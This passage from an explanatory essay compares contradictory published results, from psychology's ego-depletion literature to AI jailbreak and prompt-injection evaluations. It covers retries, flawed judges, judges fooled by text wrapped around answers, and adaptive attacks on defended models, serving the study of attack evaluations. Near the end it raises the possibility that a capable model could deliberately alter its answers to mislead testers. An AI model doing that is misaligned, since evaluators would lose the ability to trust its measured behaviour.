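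The objection has some force. If there were no effect, only 2.5% of honestly run experiments would find a significant one in the predicted direction. Researchers would have had to run about 6,000 experiments to get the 151 significant results in the 2010 data, and hide nearly all the rest. But researchers can also turn a null result into a significant one by excluding inconvenient participants, reporting only the outcomes that worked or collecting more data until a difference appears. Carter and McCullough cite a survey that estimated that between 62% and 78% of psychologists had used each of these practices. They also describe a simulation with a true effect of zero, in which publication bias alone produced an average effect of 0.35 and adding flexible analysis raised it to 0.48.

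### The excess-success test

In 2007, John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test for selective reporting that needs only the published results. It rests on statistical power, the chance that a study will get a significant result if the effect is as large as assumed. Since no study has 100% power, a set of honestly reported studies should include some nonsignificant results.

Suppose a paper reports ten studies with 60% power each, and all ten succeeded. We would expect about six successes, and the chance of ten is

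0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The researchers could have run about 17 studies and reported only these ten, leaving out seven failures. Or some of the ten may have failed until someone changed the analysis.

For a large literature, the test compares the number of significant results with the number expected from the average power. Carter and McCullough estimated the average power of the 198 ego-depletion tests at between 55% and 63%, depending on the method. At 62%, about 123 of them should have been significant, but 151 were. The probability of such an excess arising by chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

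The test has several weaknesses:

- It assumes that we can estimate power. If the true effect differs between studies, a single average may give the wrong figure. Carter and McCullough therefore split the tests into four groups by type of task, and still found an excess in three. The exception was a group of eight studies with unusually large samples, whose average effect was only 0.24.
- Its power estimates come from results that may already be inflated. This usually makes power look too high, so the test is more likely to miss bias than to exaggerate it.
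- It can't show what caused the excess. Unpublished failures and flexible analysis look the same.
- Critics can choose their targets. The behavioral scientist Uri Simonsohn objected that people who run the test on many papers and publish only the suspicious cases are being selective themselves. Carter and McCullough mention a survey of 44 papers in a leading psychology journal, 82% of which had fewer failures than expected, so a bad result doesn't set one paper apart from the rest.

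An effect can be real even when the literature on it is biased. Successes were far too common among the published antidepressant trials, but the full set, including unpublished trials, still showed that the drugs had some benefit.

### Other effects in psychology

Ego depletion is one of several such cases. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched 15 meta-analyses with large replications on the same topics. The two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the meta-analyses' effects were on average almost three times as large as the replications'. Statistical corrections for bias didn't improve the agreement much. By contrast, when Fang and colleagues rebuilt published jailbreak attacks, the success rates were on average close to the originals.

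The replications avoid publication bias because their organizers commit to reporting the results, but that may not explain the whole gap. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of the gap remains unexplained. A replication usually tests one version of an effect, whereas a meta-analysis averages many versions, some of which may really be stronger. The half-hour version of ego depletion is an example of how much the procedure can matter.

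Refutations can be exaggerated too. After a striking claim is published, a striking contradiction is also attractive to publish, so the most extreme opposite results tend to come early in a literature. In 2005, Ioannidis and Trikalinos called this the Proteus phenomenon. They compared 44 meta-analyses in molecular genetics with 37 of medical treatments, and found the pattern more often in genetics, where researchers can produce new results quickly. When only two or three studies exist and they flatly disagree, both sides may be overstated.

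Ego depletion doesn't fit this pattern. The first large replication came 18 years after the theory was proposed, and later tests of brief tasks produced results close to that replication's.

### Parapsychology as a negative control

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, treated the whole field of parapsychology as a negative control in the 2014 essay *The Control Group Is Out of Control*. Parapsychologists study claimed psychic abilities with the same experimental and statistical methods as other scientists. If psychic abilities don't exist, the field's positive results show how much evidence those methods can produce for an effect that isn't real.

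Alexander's main example was a meta-analysis in which the psychologist Daryl Bem and colleagues pooled 90 experiments on whether people can sense future events. The average effect was small, about 0.09, but the probability of getting it by chance was less than one in a billion. The experiments came from 33 laboratories, and Bem's team had checked for publication bias. A tiny probability and many successful replications are therefore not enough to show that an effect is real.

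The argument assumes that psychic abilities don't exist, so it won't persuade anyone who believes in them. It also can't show that any particular finding in another field is false. The 2010 average for ego depletion was about seven times as large as Bem's, and we can't tell from the parapsychology results alone whether bias could produce an average that large.

Alexander also discussed joint experiments in which Richard Wiseman, a skeptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believed in psychic effects, tested whether people can sense someone staring at them from another room. Each participant sat alone, connected to a device that measured the skin's electrical activity, while one experimenter watched over closed-circuit television during randomly chosen periods. Wiseman and Schlitz used the same equipment, procedure and pool of participants. In the first experiment, published in 1997, Schlitz's participants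 reacted differently when she was watching (p = 0.04), while Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). A second joint experiment had the same outcome.

An experimenter's beliefs might affect the results through the way he or she greets participants, or through unnoticed mistakes or cheating. The two experimenters' results might also have differed by chance. Each tested only 16 people in the first experiment, and with equal groups, results with p-values of 0.04 and 0.64 do not differ significantly. Neither Wiseman nor Schlitz found an effect in a third experiment, which they conducted with other researchers and published in 2006.

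## What a contradiction between papers shows

Suppose one paper reports that attacks on a system succeed 2% of the time, and another reports 96%. We can infer that at least one result is wrong if four premises hold:

1. Both papers describe the same system, with the same settings and defenses.
2. Both papers ask the same question about it. They assume the same kind of attacker, allow the same number of attempts and define success in the same way.
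3. The gap is too large for sampling error to explain.
4. Both papers present their number as a measure of the same property, such as the system's vulnerability.

Often it turns out that the papers asked different questions. Both numbers may then be right, but they can't both measure the property that the papers claim to measure, because that property has only one value. If a and b are the reported rates and V is the true value, then

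|a − b| ≤ |a − V| + |b − V|

The errors in the two reports must add up to at least the gap between them, so at least one error is half the gap or more. With rates of 2% and 96%, at least one number is off by 47 percentage points or more, whatever the true value is.

A contradiction between papers doesn't show which number is wrong, and both may be. With attack success rates we can often go further, because real successes set a lower limit on vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that none of their successful attacks had merely exploited a weakness in the scoring. If those successes are real and the attacker is realistic, the low rates understate vulnerability.

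Two papers' results don't contradict each other if the systems differ, if chance could explain the gap, or if the papers make different claims. For example, a defense paper's claim that its filter blocks 98% of a published list of attacks would remain true even if someone got past the filter with a new attack.

### Checking the premises

Two papers can use the same name for slightly different systems. Small differences in setup, like those that Beyer and colleagues tested, can change which of two similar methods looks better. Turning 2% into 96% takes a larger difference, such as a newer model or a missing defense.

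Two papers that both report an "attack success rate" may have measured different things. Mu points out that common judges define success differently. One of the six judges Mu compared, from the JailbreakRadar benchmark, can accept an incomplete or fictionalized answer, while JailMeter requires a reasonably complete one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the term ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers may be unable to tell whether two rates are comparable.

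Sampling error is easier to rule out. The 96% success rate against Meta-SecAlign comes from 80 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to 99%. That interval accounts only for chance variation among similar cases. Beyer and colleagues warn that the uncertainty about real-world robustness is probably much larger, because real requests don't all resemble those in a benchmark.

### The seven cases compared

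| Case | What conflicted | Cause | Main evidence for the cause | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Robust accuracy of up to 80%, often close to 0% when retested | Weak attacks in the original tests | Retests kept the defense and the limits on the attacker, and changed the attack | The claims of robustness |
| Language-model defenses | Attack success near 0%, then above 90% for most defenses | Stronger attacks and more attempts | Retests of the same defenses, mostly on the same benchmarks | The claims of robustness |
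| Judges | 144, 94 or 4 successes in 150 cases | Different definitions of success, and judges' mistakes | Most of the answers that researchers read only translated the request | The highest count, as a measure of harmful answers |
| Counting rules | 89% for one attack, 31% for another | Best of 392 answers compared with a single answer | A rerun calculated both kinds of rate from the same answers | The claim that one attack was better |
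| Rebuilt jailbreaks | 94% on GPT-4o, 0% on GPT-5.1 | Different models | The rebuilt attack still reached 86% on GPT-4o | Only the assumption that a rate carries over to other models |
| Antipsychotics | Each company's drug beat its rival's | Probably selective emphasis | The circle disappeared when researchers used one outcome for every trial | Mainly the claims, though sponsorship may also have shifted some numbers |
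| Ego depletion | An effect of 0.62 in pooled studies, 0.04 in a large replication | Probably publication bias and flexible analysis | Too many significant results in the published studies | The pooled number, as an estimate of the effect |

In most of these cases, the numbers were acceptable answers to narrow questions, and the mistake was using them to answer a broader one. The exceptions are the judges and ego depletion, where the highest numbers were almost certainly inflated.

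Some of the causes are better established than others. Schwinn and Geisler changed only the attack when they retested Circuit Breakers, so the attack must explain the higher success rate. Nobody could run a test like that on decades of psychology studies, so researchers had to infer publication bias from patterns in the results. Even in the clearest cases, someone had to run another experiment or read the models' answers to find out what caused the contradiction.

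### Construct validity when tests disagree

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they measure traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how evidence can support or undermine such a measurement. They call the trait a construct and define it by how we expect it to relate to other traits and to behavior. If a test measures anxiety, for example, people with high scores should sweat more when told they failed an exam.

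If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should normally correlate. When they don't, Cronbach and Meehl say, either test or the construct itself may be faulty. "Safety" may be a faulty construct. If one model resists every published jailbreak but can be jailbroken by a persistent expert, and the reverse is true of another, a single safety score would hide the difference.

People may also use one word for two constructs. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open attacks on other people, while the other includes hostility that people keep to themselves. The same evidence could convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Similarly, one team may use "robust" to mean that a model withstands known attacks, and another to mean that it withstands anything an attacker might try.

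They also argue that validity belongs to the inferences people draw from a test, not to the test itself: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 1.9% rate for Meta-SecAlign supports inferences about attacks written in advance, but not about attackers who can adapt.

When a result conflicts with a theory, researchers may decide that the test was flawed or that the theory needs changing. Cronbach and Meehl accept either response but require new data to support it, because otherwise the researchers may be fitting an explanation to the result. Vohs met this standard in the ego-depletion dispute by helping to lead a new test after objecting to the first large replication.

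A developer can reasonably keep working on a test that has produced a puzzling result, but Cronbach and Meehl say that others shouldn't base final decisions on it until the evidence is available. For a company choosing a defense, an unexplained contradiction is therefore a reason not to rely on the defense paper's low attack success rate, even if nobody yet knows which paper's number is wrong.

A new measure that disagrees with an established one isn't necessarily wrong. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched what they felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fit better with the laws of physics, so we now trust them more. An adaptive attack that contradicts a familiar benchmark may likewise be the better measure.

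### Testing two properties with two methods

A test score depends partly on the trait the test is meant to measure and partly on the method it uses. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating the two by measuring at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

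One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy had a correlation of 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have been rating how much they liked the child overall. The word test was also unreliable, which would have lowered the second correlation even if the ratings were sound.

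Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with correlations clearly above zero. This is convergent validity.
- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- They should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

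The last three concern discriminant validity, which means that measures of different traits should give different results.

In this invented example, two teams each rank the same 20 models by how well they resist jailbreaks and prompt injections. One team uses a fixed list of published attacks, and the other uses an adaptive attacker. The numbers in parentheses show how closely each ranking matches the one the team gets when it repeats the test.

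| | Jailbreaks, fixed list | Injections, fixed list | Jailbreaks, adaptive | Injections, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, fixed list | (0.95) | | | |
| Injections, fixed list | 0.80 | (0.93) | | |
| Jailbreaks, adaptive | 0.25 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Injections, adaptive | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | (0.88) |

All four rankings are reproducible, but the two measures of jailbreak resistance correlate at only 0.25, and the two measures of injection resistance correlate at only 0.30. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that the methods agree. The two fixed-list tests should measure different things, but they correlate at 0.80. They may mainly show which developers have trained their models on published attacks.

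The adaptive tests aren't clearly valid either, because they agree more with each other (0.45) than with the fixed-list tests of the same property. Campbell and Fiske say that when two methods don't agree, both may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. A third method, such as having people attack the models, could help decide between these explanations.

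The correlations in the table show whether two tests rank models in the same order, not whether they produce similar success rates. If adaptive attacks succeeded exactly 50 percentage points more often than fixed ones on every model, the correlation would be 1. The fixed list would then correctly identify the safest model but greatly overstate how safe it is.

### What reviews of AI benchmarks find

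Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. They found the following:

- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks of alignment often had this problem, because they measure things like "harmlessness".
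- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The reviewers were generous here, and counted authors' suggestions that their design better reflected what users want.
- 35.2% compared the results with those of other benchmarks for similar things, which is the minimum needed to check whether different methods agree.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. With the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a difference is more than chance.

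These percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when two reviewers assessed the same articles (0.524, where 1 is perfect). Only 8.1% of the articles were about alignment, so the figures describe language-model benchmarks in general, not tests of attacks and defenses.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach for AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often didn't, and many correlations were close to zero or negative. A model can therefore look safe on one refusal benchmark and unsafe on another, even if both were run correctly.

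They also found a benchmark that may measure the wrong thing. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

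Some benchmarks worked as intended. Tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) ranked models in roughly opposite orders, as we would expect if cautious models tend to refuse too much.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that safety benchmarks are badly made. They grouped the benchmarks under broad labels, and a concept like bias may have several only loosely related parts. But this is also a reason not to treat one benchmark's result as a measure of safety in general.

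### Objections to the argument

When a later attack breaks a defense, the weakness was there from the start, because the defended model didn't change in the meantime. The original paper may still have been right about the attacks available at the time, if the defense failed only because attackers improved. But attackers often didn't need new ideas. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attack ideas were enough when applied carefully to each defense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) notes that many image-classifier defenses fell to standard attacks that already existed when the defenses came out.

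The objection is stronger when an attack is new. A defense team can't test against an attack that nobody has invented, and may have done everything reasonable. If the new attack succeeds, it would still be true that no attack known on a certain date succeeded more than 2% of the time, but no longer true that the defense works in general.

Attack papers often target models without added defenses, so in many pairs of papers, the high success rate in the attack paper doesn't contradict the low rate in the defense paper. Two results can contradict each other only if they describe the same system. The results for Circuit Breakers and Meta-SecAlign meet this requirement, because the later teams attacked the defended models.

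Some researchers attack a system only to prove that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of testing valuable and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. A single real success refutes a claim that no attack can get through, whatever the attack's success rate, but it can't refute a claim that attacks rarely succeed. If researchers also use their success rate to compare attacks or models, the rate has to meet the usual standards of measurement.

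Differences between systems may also be real. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* used the same procedure for every system and found that jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, though the increase varied between systems. Benchmarks are meant to find such differences. This variation doesn't affect the argument from contradiction, which concerns two results for the same system.

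Even so, some differences between systems are weak evidence of how well they resist attack. HarmBench counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some developers never trained their models to avoid this, so those models may do it without any attack. Their higher failure rates would then reflect a design choice rather than a defeated safeguard.

### Agreement can mislead too

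Two papers that agree can both be wrong if they share the same mistake. Suppose an attack actually succeeds 5% of the time, and an attack team and a defense team both test it with the keyword judge from *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. Because that judge counts more than half of failed attacks as successes, both teams would report a success rate of about 55%, which is 50 percentage points too high. Nobody would have reason to suspect a problem until a third team, using the GPT-4 judge from the same paper, contradicted them by reporting about 9%.

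Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, from validity, which is supported by agreement between methods that are as different as possible. The first two teams used the same judge, so their agreement shows only that their result is reliable.

Desai and colleagues found signs of this problem in real benchmarks. They tested whether benchmarks gave more similar rankings when they measured the same concept or when they both used a language model as judge. Both using a language model judge predicted similar rankings better, and once they accounted for this, measuring the same concept no longer made the rankings more similar. Benchmarks with such judges also tend to share other features, such as longer answers, so the judges may not fully explain the similarity.

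Switching to a different language model as judge may not make a test independent. Gao added text around models' answers without changing the answers themselves, which fooled every general-purpose language model tested as a judge but not the specially trained classifier. Two teams could therefore use judges from different companies and still make the same mistakes.

A judge's overall success rate can be nearly right even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In one of Mu's tests, people labeled 73 of 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, or 22%. Mu's figures imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85 successes, or 26%. But about 30 of those 85 answers were failures, and the judge missed about 18 of the 73 real successes. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking a judge's verdicts one answer at a time, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

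## Checks to run across two bodies of papers

Suppose a team publishes a language model with a new defense and reports that attacks succeed on 2% of 100 harmful requests. The team tried published attack prompts, took one response per request, and doesn't say how accurate its judge is. A second team attacks the same defended model with a new method and reports success on 96% of the same requests. It took 50 responses per request and counted a success if its judge flagged any of the 50 as harmful. That judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses.

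These two papers are invented, but Gao opens with almost the same puzzle, in which 95% is reported for an attack and 3% for a defense. Eight checks can help readers interpret such numbers.

| Check | Data it needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Match the conditions | Both papers, with their settings and code | Established practice |
| Convert to the same number of attempts | Number of successes for each request | Tested on AI results |
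| Rescore with one judge | Saved responses and a sample labeled by people | Tested on AI results |
| Run controls | Access to the system | Tested on AI results |
| Compare with the best known attack | Later attacks on the same defended system | Established practice for image classifiers, tested on language models |
| Look for circles and failed loops | At least three overlapping comparisons | Proposal carried over from medicine |
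| Test for too many successes | Sample sizes and results of many comparisons | Proposal carried over from psychology |
| Fix the outcome in advance and have others retest | An agreed plan and an outside team | Retests tested on AI results, fixed outcomes carried over from medicine and psychology |

### Match the conditions

Readers can start by listing each paper's system, attacker, number of attempts and judge. Every difference is a possible cause of the gap between the results. In the example, the system and the requests match, but the attack, the number of responses and the judge differ.

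Some differences are too small for most papers to mention. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the automated search for strings, on Llama 2, which begins each answer with an invisible space. After 250 steps, the attack succeeded on 91% of requests when their program allowed for the space and 63% when it didn't.

The version of a benchmark can matter too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) lists faults in the simulated tools of several benchmarks, including AgentDojo, whose car rental tool gives the end time in its confirmation message but not in its records. Such a fault may not change any published rate, but two teams using different versions could be running slightly different tests.

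This check misleads readers who assume the first mismatch they find explains the contradictory results. Finding the cause requires changing one condition at a time, as Schwinn and Geisler did when they changed only the attack in their retest of Circuit Breakers.

### Convert both rates to the same number of attempts

If the gap shrinks once both papers have the same number of attempts, retries caused part of it. Converting a rate to fewer attempts is easy when a paper has saved the verdict on every response. If c of n responses to a request were successes, the chance that K responses picked at random include at least one success is

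1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. A request with 5 successes in 50 responses would succeed in about 69% of tests that allowed 10 responses.

Converting a success rate to more attempts is harder. The defense paper's 2% could stay at 2% after 50 attempts if the same two requests always succeed and the others never do, but it would reach 64% if every request has a 2% chance on each attempt. The 2% is also uncertain, since 2 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. If every request had a 7% chance on each attempt, 50 attempts would bring the rate to 97%. Retries alone could conceivably explain the whole gap, but only if the successes were spread evenly across requests.

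Taking ten responses per request instead of one would narrow this range considerably. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, their method used ten attempts per request to predict the success rate after 50, and was off by 0.25 percentage points, compared with almost 23 for the simple formula. Their method also remained fairly accurate with fewer requests. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the average error in its predictions for larger numbers of attempts from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

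The prediction can fail when requests fall into distinct groups. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a version of the method to an attack that worked almost every time on some requests and rarely on many others. No single curve of the kind Feng and colleagues use could describe both groups. A rate of 0% also has a margin of error. For a test with no successes, the paper gives an upper limit of 3.6%, which is the figure for 100 requests.

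Comparing attacks with equal numbers of attempts can still be unfair if one attack has several versions. Luo and Han set a fixed number of queries for each group of attacks, so an attack with more versions gets fewer queries per version.

### Rescore the saved responses with one judge

If scoring both papers' responses with one judge brings the two rates closer together, the original judges caused part of the gap. The judge must also be accurate enough for the number of attempts, and the attack paper's judge in the example is not.

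Suppose the defended model never complies with any request. The judge still flags each response 5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 responses is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A perfectly safe system would therefore score 92% on average, and about one time in nine it would score 96% or more by chance. So the 96% is weak evidence that the model ever complied.

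The usual correction for judge errors gives an estimate of the true rate. If the judge always flags something when the model has really complied, the estimate is

(0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 48%

But given the margin of error around the 96%, this estimate could be anywhere from 0% to about 86%. If the judge had flagged one fewer request, the estimate would have been 13 points lower.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction and adds a confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also considers a method that takes the success rate in the human-labeled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the labeled ones.

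The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they all came from the same five requests, a safe system would score only 5%, and at least 91 of the attack paper's 96 successes would be real. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges are much less accurate on some requests than on others, so a safe system's score is probably between 5% and 92%.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking a judge by hand on about 100 responses for each new attack or defense. This is enough to catch a bad judge when each request gets one response, but not when it gets 50. If people found that the judge had made 5 mistakes on 100 harmless responses, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. Over 50 attempts per request, a safe system's measured attack success rate could then be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. To keep that rate below 5%, the judge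 would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless response in 1,000. Confirming this would take about 2,900 harmless responses with no mistakes.

Having people read the responses that the judge flagged is easier. If the model never complied, there should be about 250 flagged responses among the attack paper's 5,000, or two or three per request. Readers can move on to the next request as soon as they find one real success.

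This works less well if the attack stopped at the first flagged response, because a mistake by the judge may have ended the search before a real success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request. In one of its comparisons, an attack that samples up to 10,000 responses per request fell from the highest success rate to the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

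Using the same judge for both papers doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the attack paper's judge rescored the defense paper's 98 failures, it would add about five false successes. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on almost 5.3 million responses and found that their scores differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

They also re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge rated about 88% of o1's responses and 79% of Claude's as safe, a statistically significant difference. Human judges rated 92% and 90% as safe, and the difference was no longer significant.

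### Run controls

Sending the plain requests 50 times each, with the attack paper's settings and judge, would show what the new attack adds. If the plain requests also score about 92%, the paper's result is almost no evidence that the attack works. If they score 5%, either the attack gets the model to comply or it produces garbled responses that the judge wrongly counts as compliance. The low score doesn't rule out judge error, because a plain refusal is easier to judge than a garbled answer. People would have to read some of the responses to the attack to find out which explanation is right.

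Another control tests the scoring procedure without the model. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out multi-stage analyses, confirms that an agent that does nothing scores 0 and that every reference solution scores 1. In the example, testers could run the attack paper's scoring program on 50 harmless responses per request. The correct result is 0%, and any higher result is due to errors by the judge.

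A control is useful only if a bad procedure would fail it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested scoring rules written by language models, and used answerable questions to check that the rules didn't just reward refusing to answer. The rules passed in all 144 cases. But a crude rule that the paper had already shown to be easy to exploit also passed in all 36 of its cases, so the researchers conclude that their control catches only gross failures. For the jailbreak example, testers could check whether keyword matching, which is known to be unreliable, fails the control.

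The defense paper needs a control with harmless requests, since its 2% says little unless the model still does useful work.

### Compare the claim with the best attack known

For each defense, readers can look up the highest attack success rate anyone has achieved on the same system within the defense's threat model. If that rate is well above what the defense paper claimed, the claim doesn't hold for that kind of attacker. RobustBench does this for image classifiers by publishing the lowest accuracy found with any attack.

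The 96% in the example doesn't qualify until people have confirmed the successes, but they don't need to confirm all of them. If they confirm successes on 20 requests, an attacker with 50 attempts can get harmful answers to at least 20% of this test set, ten times the defense paper's figure.

This check can make an obscure defense look strong just because nobody has tried to break it. It can also make a defense look weak if the attack needed access that the threat model rules out.

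### Look for circles and failed loops

The circle among the antipsychotic trials suggests a similar check for defenses. If three papers report that defense A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, they can't all have used the same attack, model, requests and judge. The results may still all be right. For example, rewording requests works better than a safety instruction against one attack and worse against another.

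In drug trials, researchers can also add up the differences between drugs. Researchers can't add attack success rates this way, but they can multiply odds ratios. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures.

Suppose the defense paper in the example also reports a 10% attack success rate against a rival defense, compared with 2% against its own. The odds of a successful attack are then 5.4 times lower with the new defense than with the rival. The rival's paper reports a drop from 40% without a defense to 10%, which lowers the odds by a factor of 6. Together, the two papers imply that the new defense should lower the odds by a factor of about 33 compared with no defense. But a third paper tests this directly and reports a drop from 40% to 30%, a factor of only 1.6. With 100 requests in each test, the mismatch is more than three standard errors on a logarithmic scale,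 so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A failed loop doesn't show which paper is wrong. If the third team used an adaptive attack, the loop should fail. The calculation also doesn't work when a rate is 0% or 100%, which is common in these papers.

### Test for too many successes

Readers can also apply psychology's excess-success test to papers that compare defenses. If the true rates are 10% and 2%, a test with 100 requests per defense has about a two-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Ten such tests would all find one only about 2% of the time, so ten significant results in ten papers would be suspicious.

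The test is useful only for modest differences. A difference between 2% and 96% on 100 requests will be statistically significant almost every time, so a long run of such results proves nothing. Many papers also report no statistical tests. Papers often use the same requests and models, so their results aren't independent.

### Fix the outcome in advance and have others retest

Before a retest, both teams can agree in writing on the exact system, the requests, the attacker's access and number of attempts, the judge, and the result that would refute the defense's claim. In the example, they might agree that the defense fails if people confirm harmful answers to more than 10 of the 100 requests within 50 attempts. This makes it less likely that one side will object after seeing the results, as Baumeister and Vohs did with the first large ego-depletion replication.

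The retest plan should leave the choice of attack to the attacker. An adaptive attacker has to change methods after seeing how the system responds, so fixing the attack in advance would make the retest static.

AI researchers can register experiments in advance, as psychologists do. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* registered its second experiment before running it. The paper still calls the experiment post hoc, because the researchers planned it after their first one found no effect.

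Outsiders aren't automatically neutral, since people who specialize in attacks benefit from breaking defenses.

### What would settle the example

The two papers fill two cells of a table that should have six.

| | 1 response per request | 50 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | Missing | Missing |
| Published attacks | 2% | Missing |
| New attack | Available from the attack paper's verdicts, if saved | 96%, possibly all judge errors |

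The defense paper's 2% doesn't cover retries or attacks designed for this defense. To fill the remaining cells, testers need 5,000 responses to plain requests and 5,000 to the published attacks, which also provide the single-response rates. They also need people to read the flagged responses.

If the readers find no real successes among the new attack's flagged responses, the attack paper has no evidence against the defense. If they confirm most of the 96, the defense doesn't stop a persistent attacker. In that case, a high rate for published attacks after 50 attempts would mean that retries were enough, while a low rate would mean that the new attack succeeded because of its method.

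The single-response rate for the new attack can also help show whether the model complied. The judge should have flagged about 5% of the 5,000 responses if the model never complied, or about 6.9% if it complied once for every request. Sampling error is only about 0.3 points, so the two cases are easy to tell apart, but only if the judge's error rate is known almost exactly.

### Published recommendations

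Chouldechova et al., Nguyen et al., and Beyer et al. all recommend comparing results under the same conditions and checking the judge, but they emphasize different problems.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that can support the intended conclusion, choose requests that a model should refuse, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. They add that any new jailbreak scored on its best attempt should beat plain requests repeated the same number of times.

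Nguyen and colleagues also call for this control and recommend showing how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. They recommend using separate judges to guide an attack and to score it, and checking that a judge gives the same verdict when it scores the same response again or when only the formatting changes.

Beyer and colleagues focus more on statistics and standard procedures. They want larger benchmarks, full test sets instead of small selections, and attacks compared at either equal resources or equal success rates. Of the three teams, only they include testing whether a defense refuses harmless requests in their main recommendations. They also recommend using several judges, but *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which shares several authors with their paper, later found that averaging judges' scores didn't solve the problem.

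None of the three lists of recommendations includes checking for circles, testing for too many successes or specifying outcomes in advance. Those checks apply mainly to groups of papers, while the lists are mostly for people writing a single paper.

### The case for tolerating present practice

Beyer and colleagues also argue, on the other side, that small test sets make research faster and cheaper, especially at universities, and can be enough when an effect is large. They cite an attack paper that made a convincing case with only 50 requests, and a study in which 100 well-chosen questions gave a reliable estimate of performance on a test with more than 15,000. They suggest that no perfect definition of a harmful answer may exist, and that researchers are steadily improving their judges. Other fields have also advanced with flawed measures. Image generators, for example, improved quickly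 even though critics found that the standard scores often didn't match human perception.

In the invented example, testing more requests would hardly help. The gap is far larger than sampling error, and 10,000 requests scored the same way would have the same problem with the judge.

The comparison with image generation is less convincing. Anyone can see that a generated picture is bad, but a defense paper's results don't show how the defense would hold up against attacks the team didn't try. Image classifiers are a closer parallel, and Beyer and colleagues themselves attribute the slow progress there partly to faulty evaluations.

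Beyer and colleagues also raise the possibility that a capable model could deliberately change its answers to mislead testers. None of the eight checks would reliably detect this, because they all rely on the model's responses. The group suggests that researchers may need to study what happens inside the model instead.

### Costs and missing records

The controls take less computation than some attacks. Preparing 100 requests with GCG takes about 25.6 million runs of the model. A 500-token response takes about 500 runs (a token is a word or part of a word), so generating the 10,000 responses missing from the example would take about 5 million. Human reading takes more effort per response, but readers need only the flagged ones. Retests with adaptive attacks take the most effort of any check because they require experts.

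Beyer and colleagues point out that shortcuts can shift work to other teams. When a team tests only a selection of requests, anyone who wants to compare results must rerun the older methods on the same selection.

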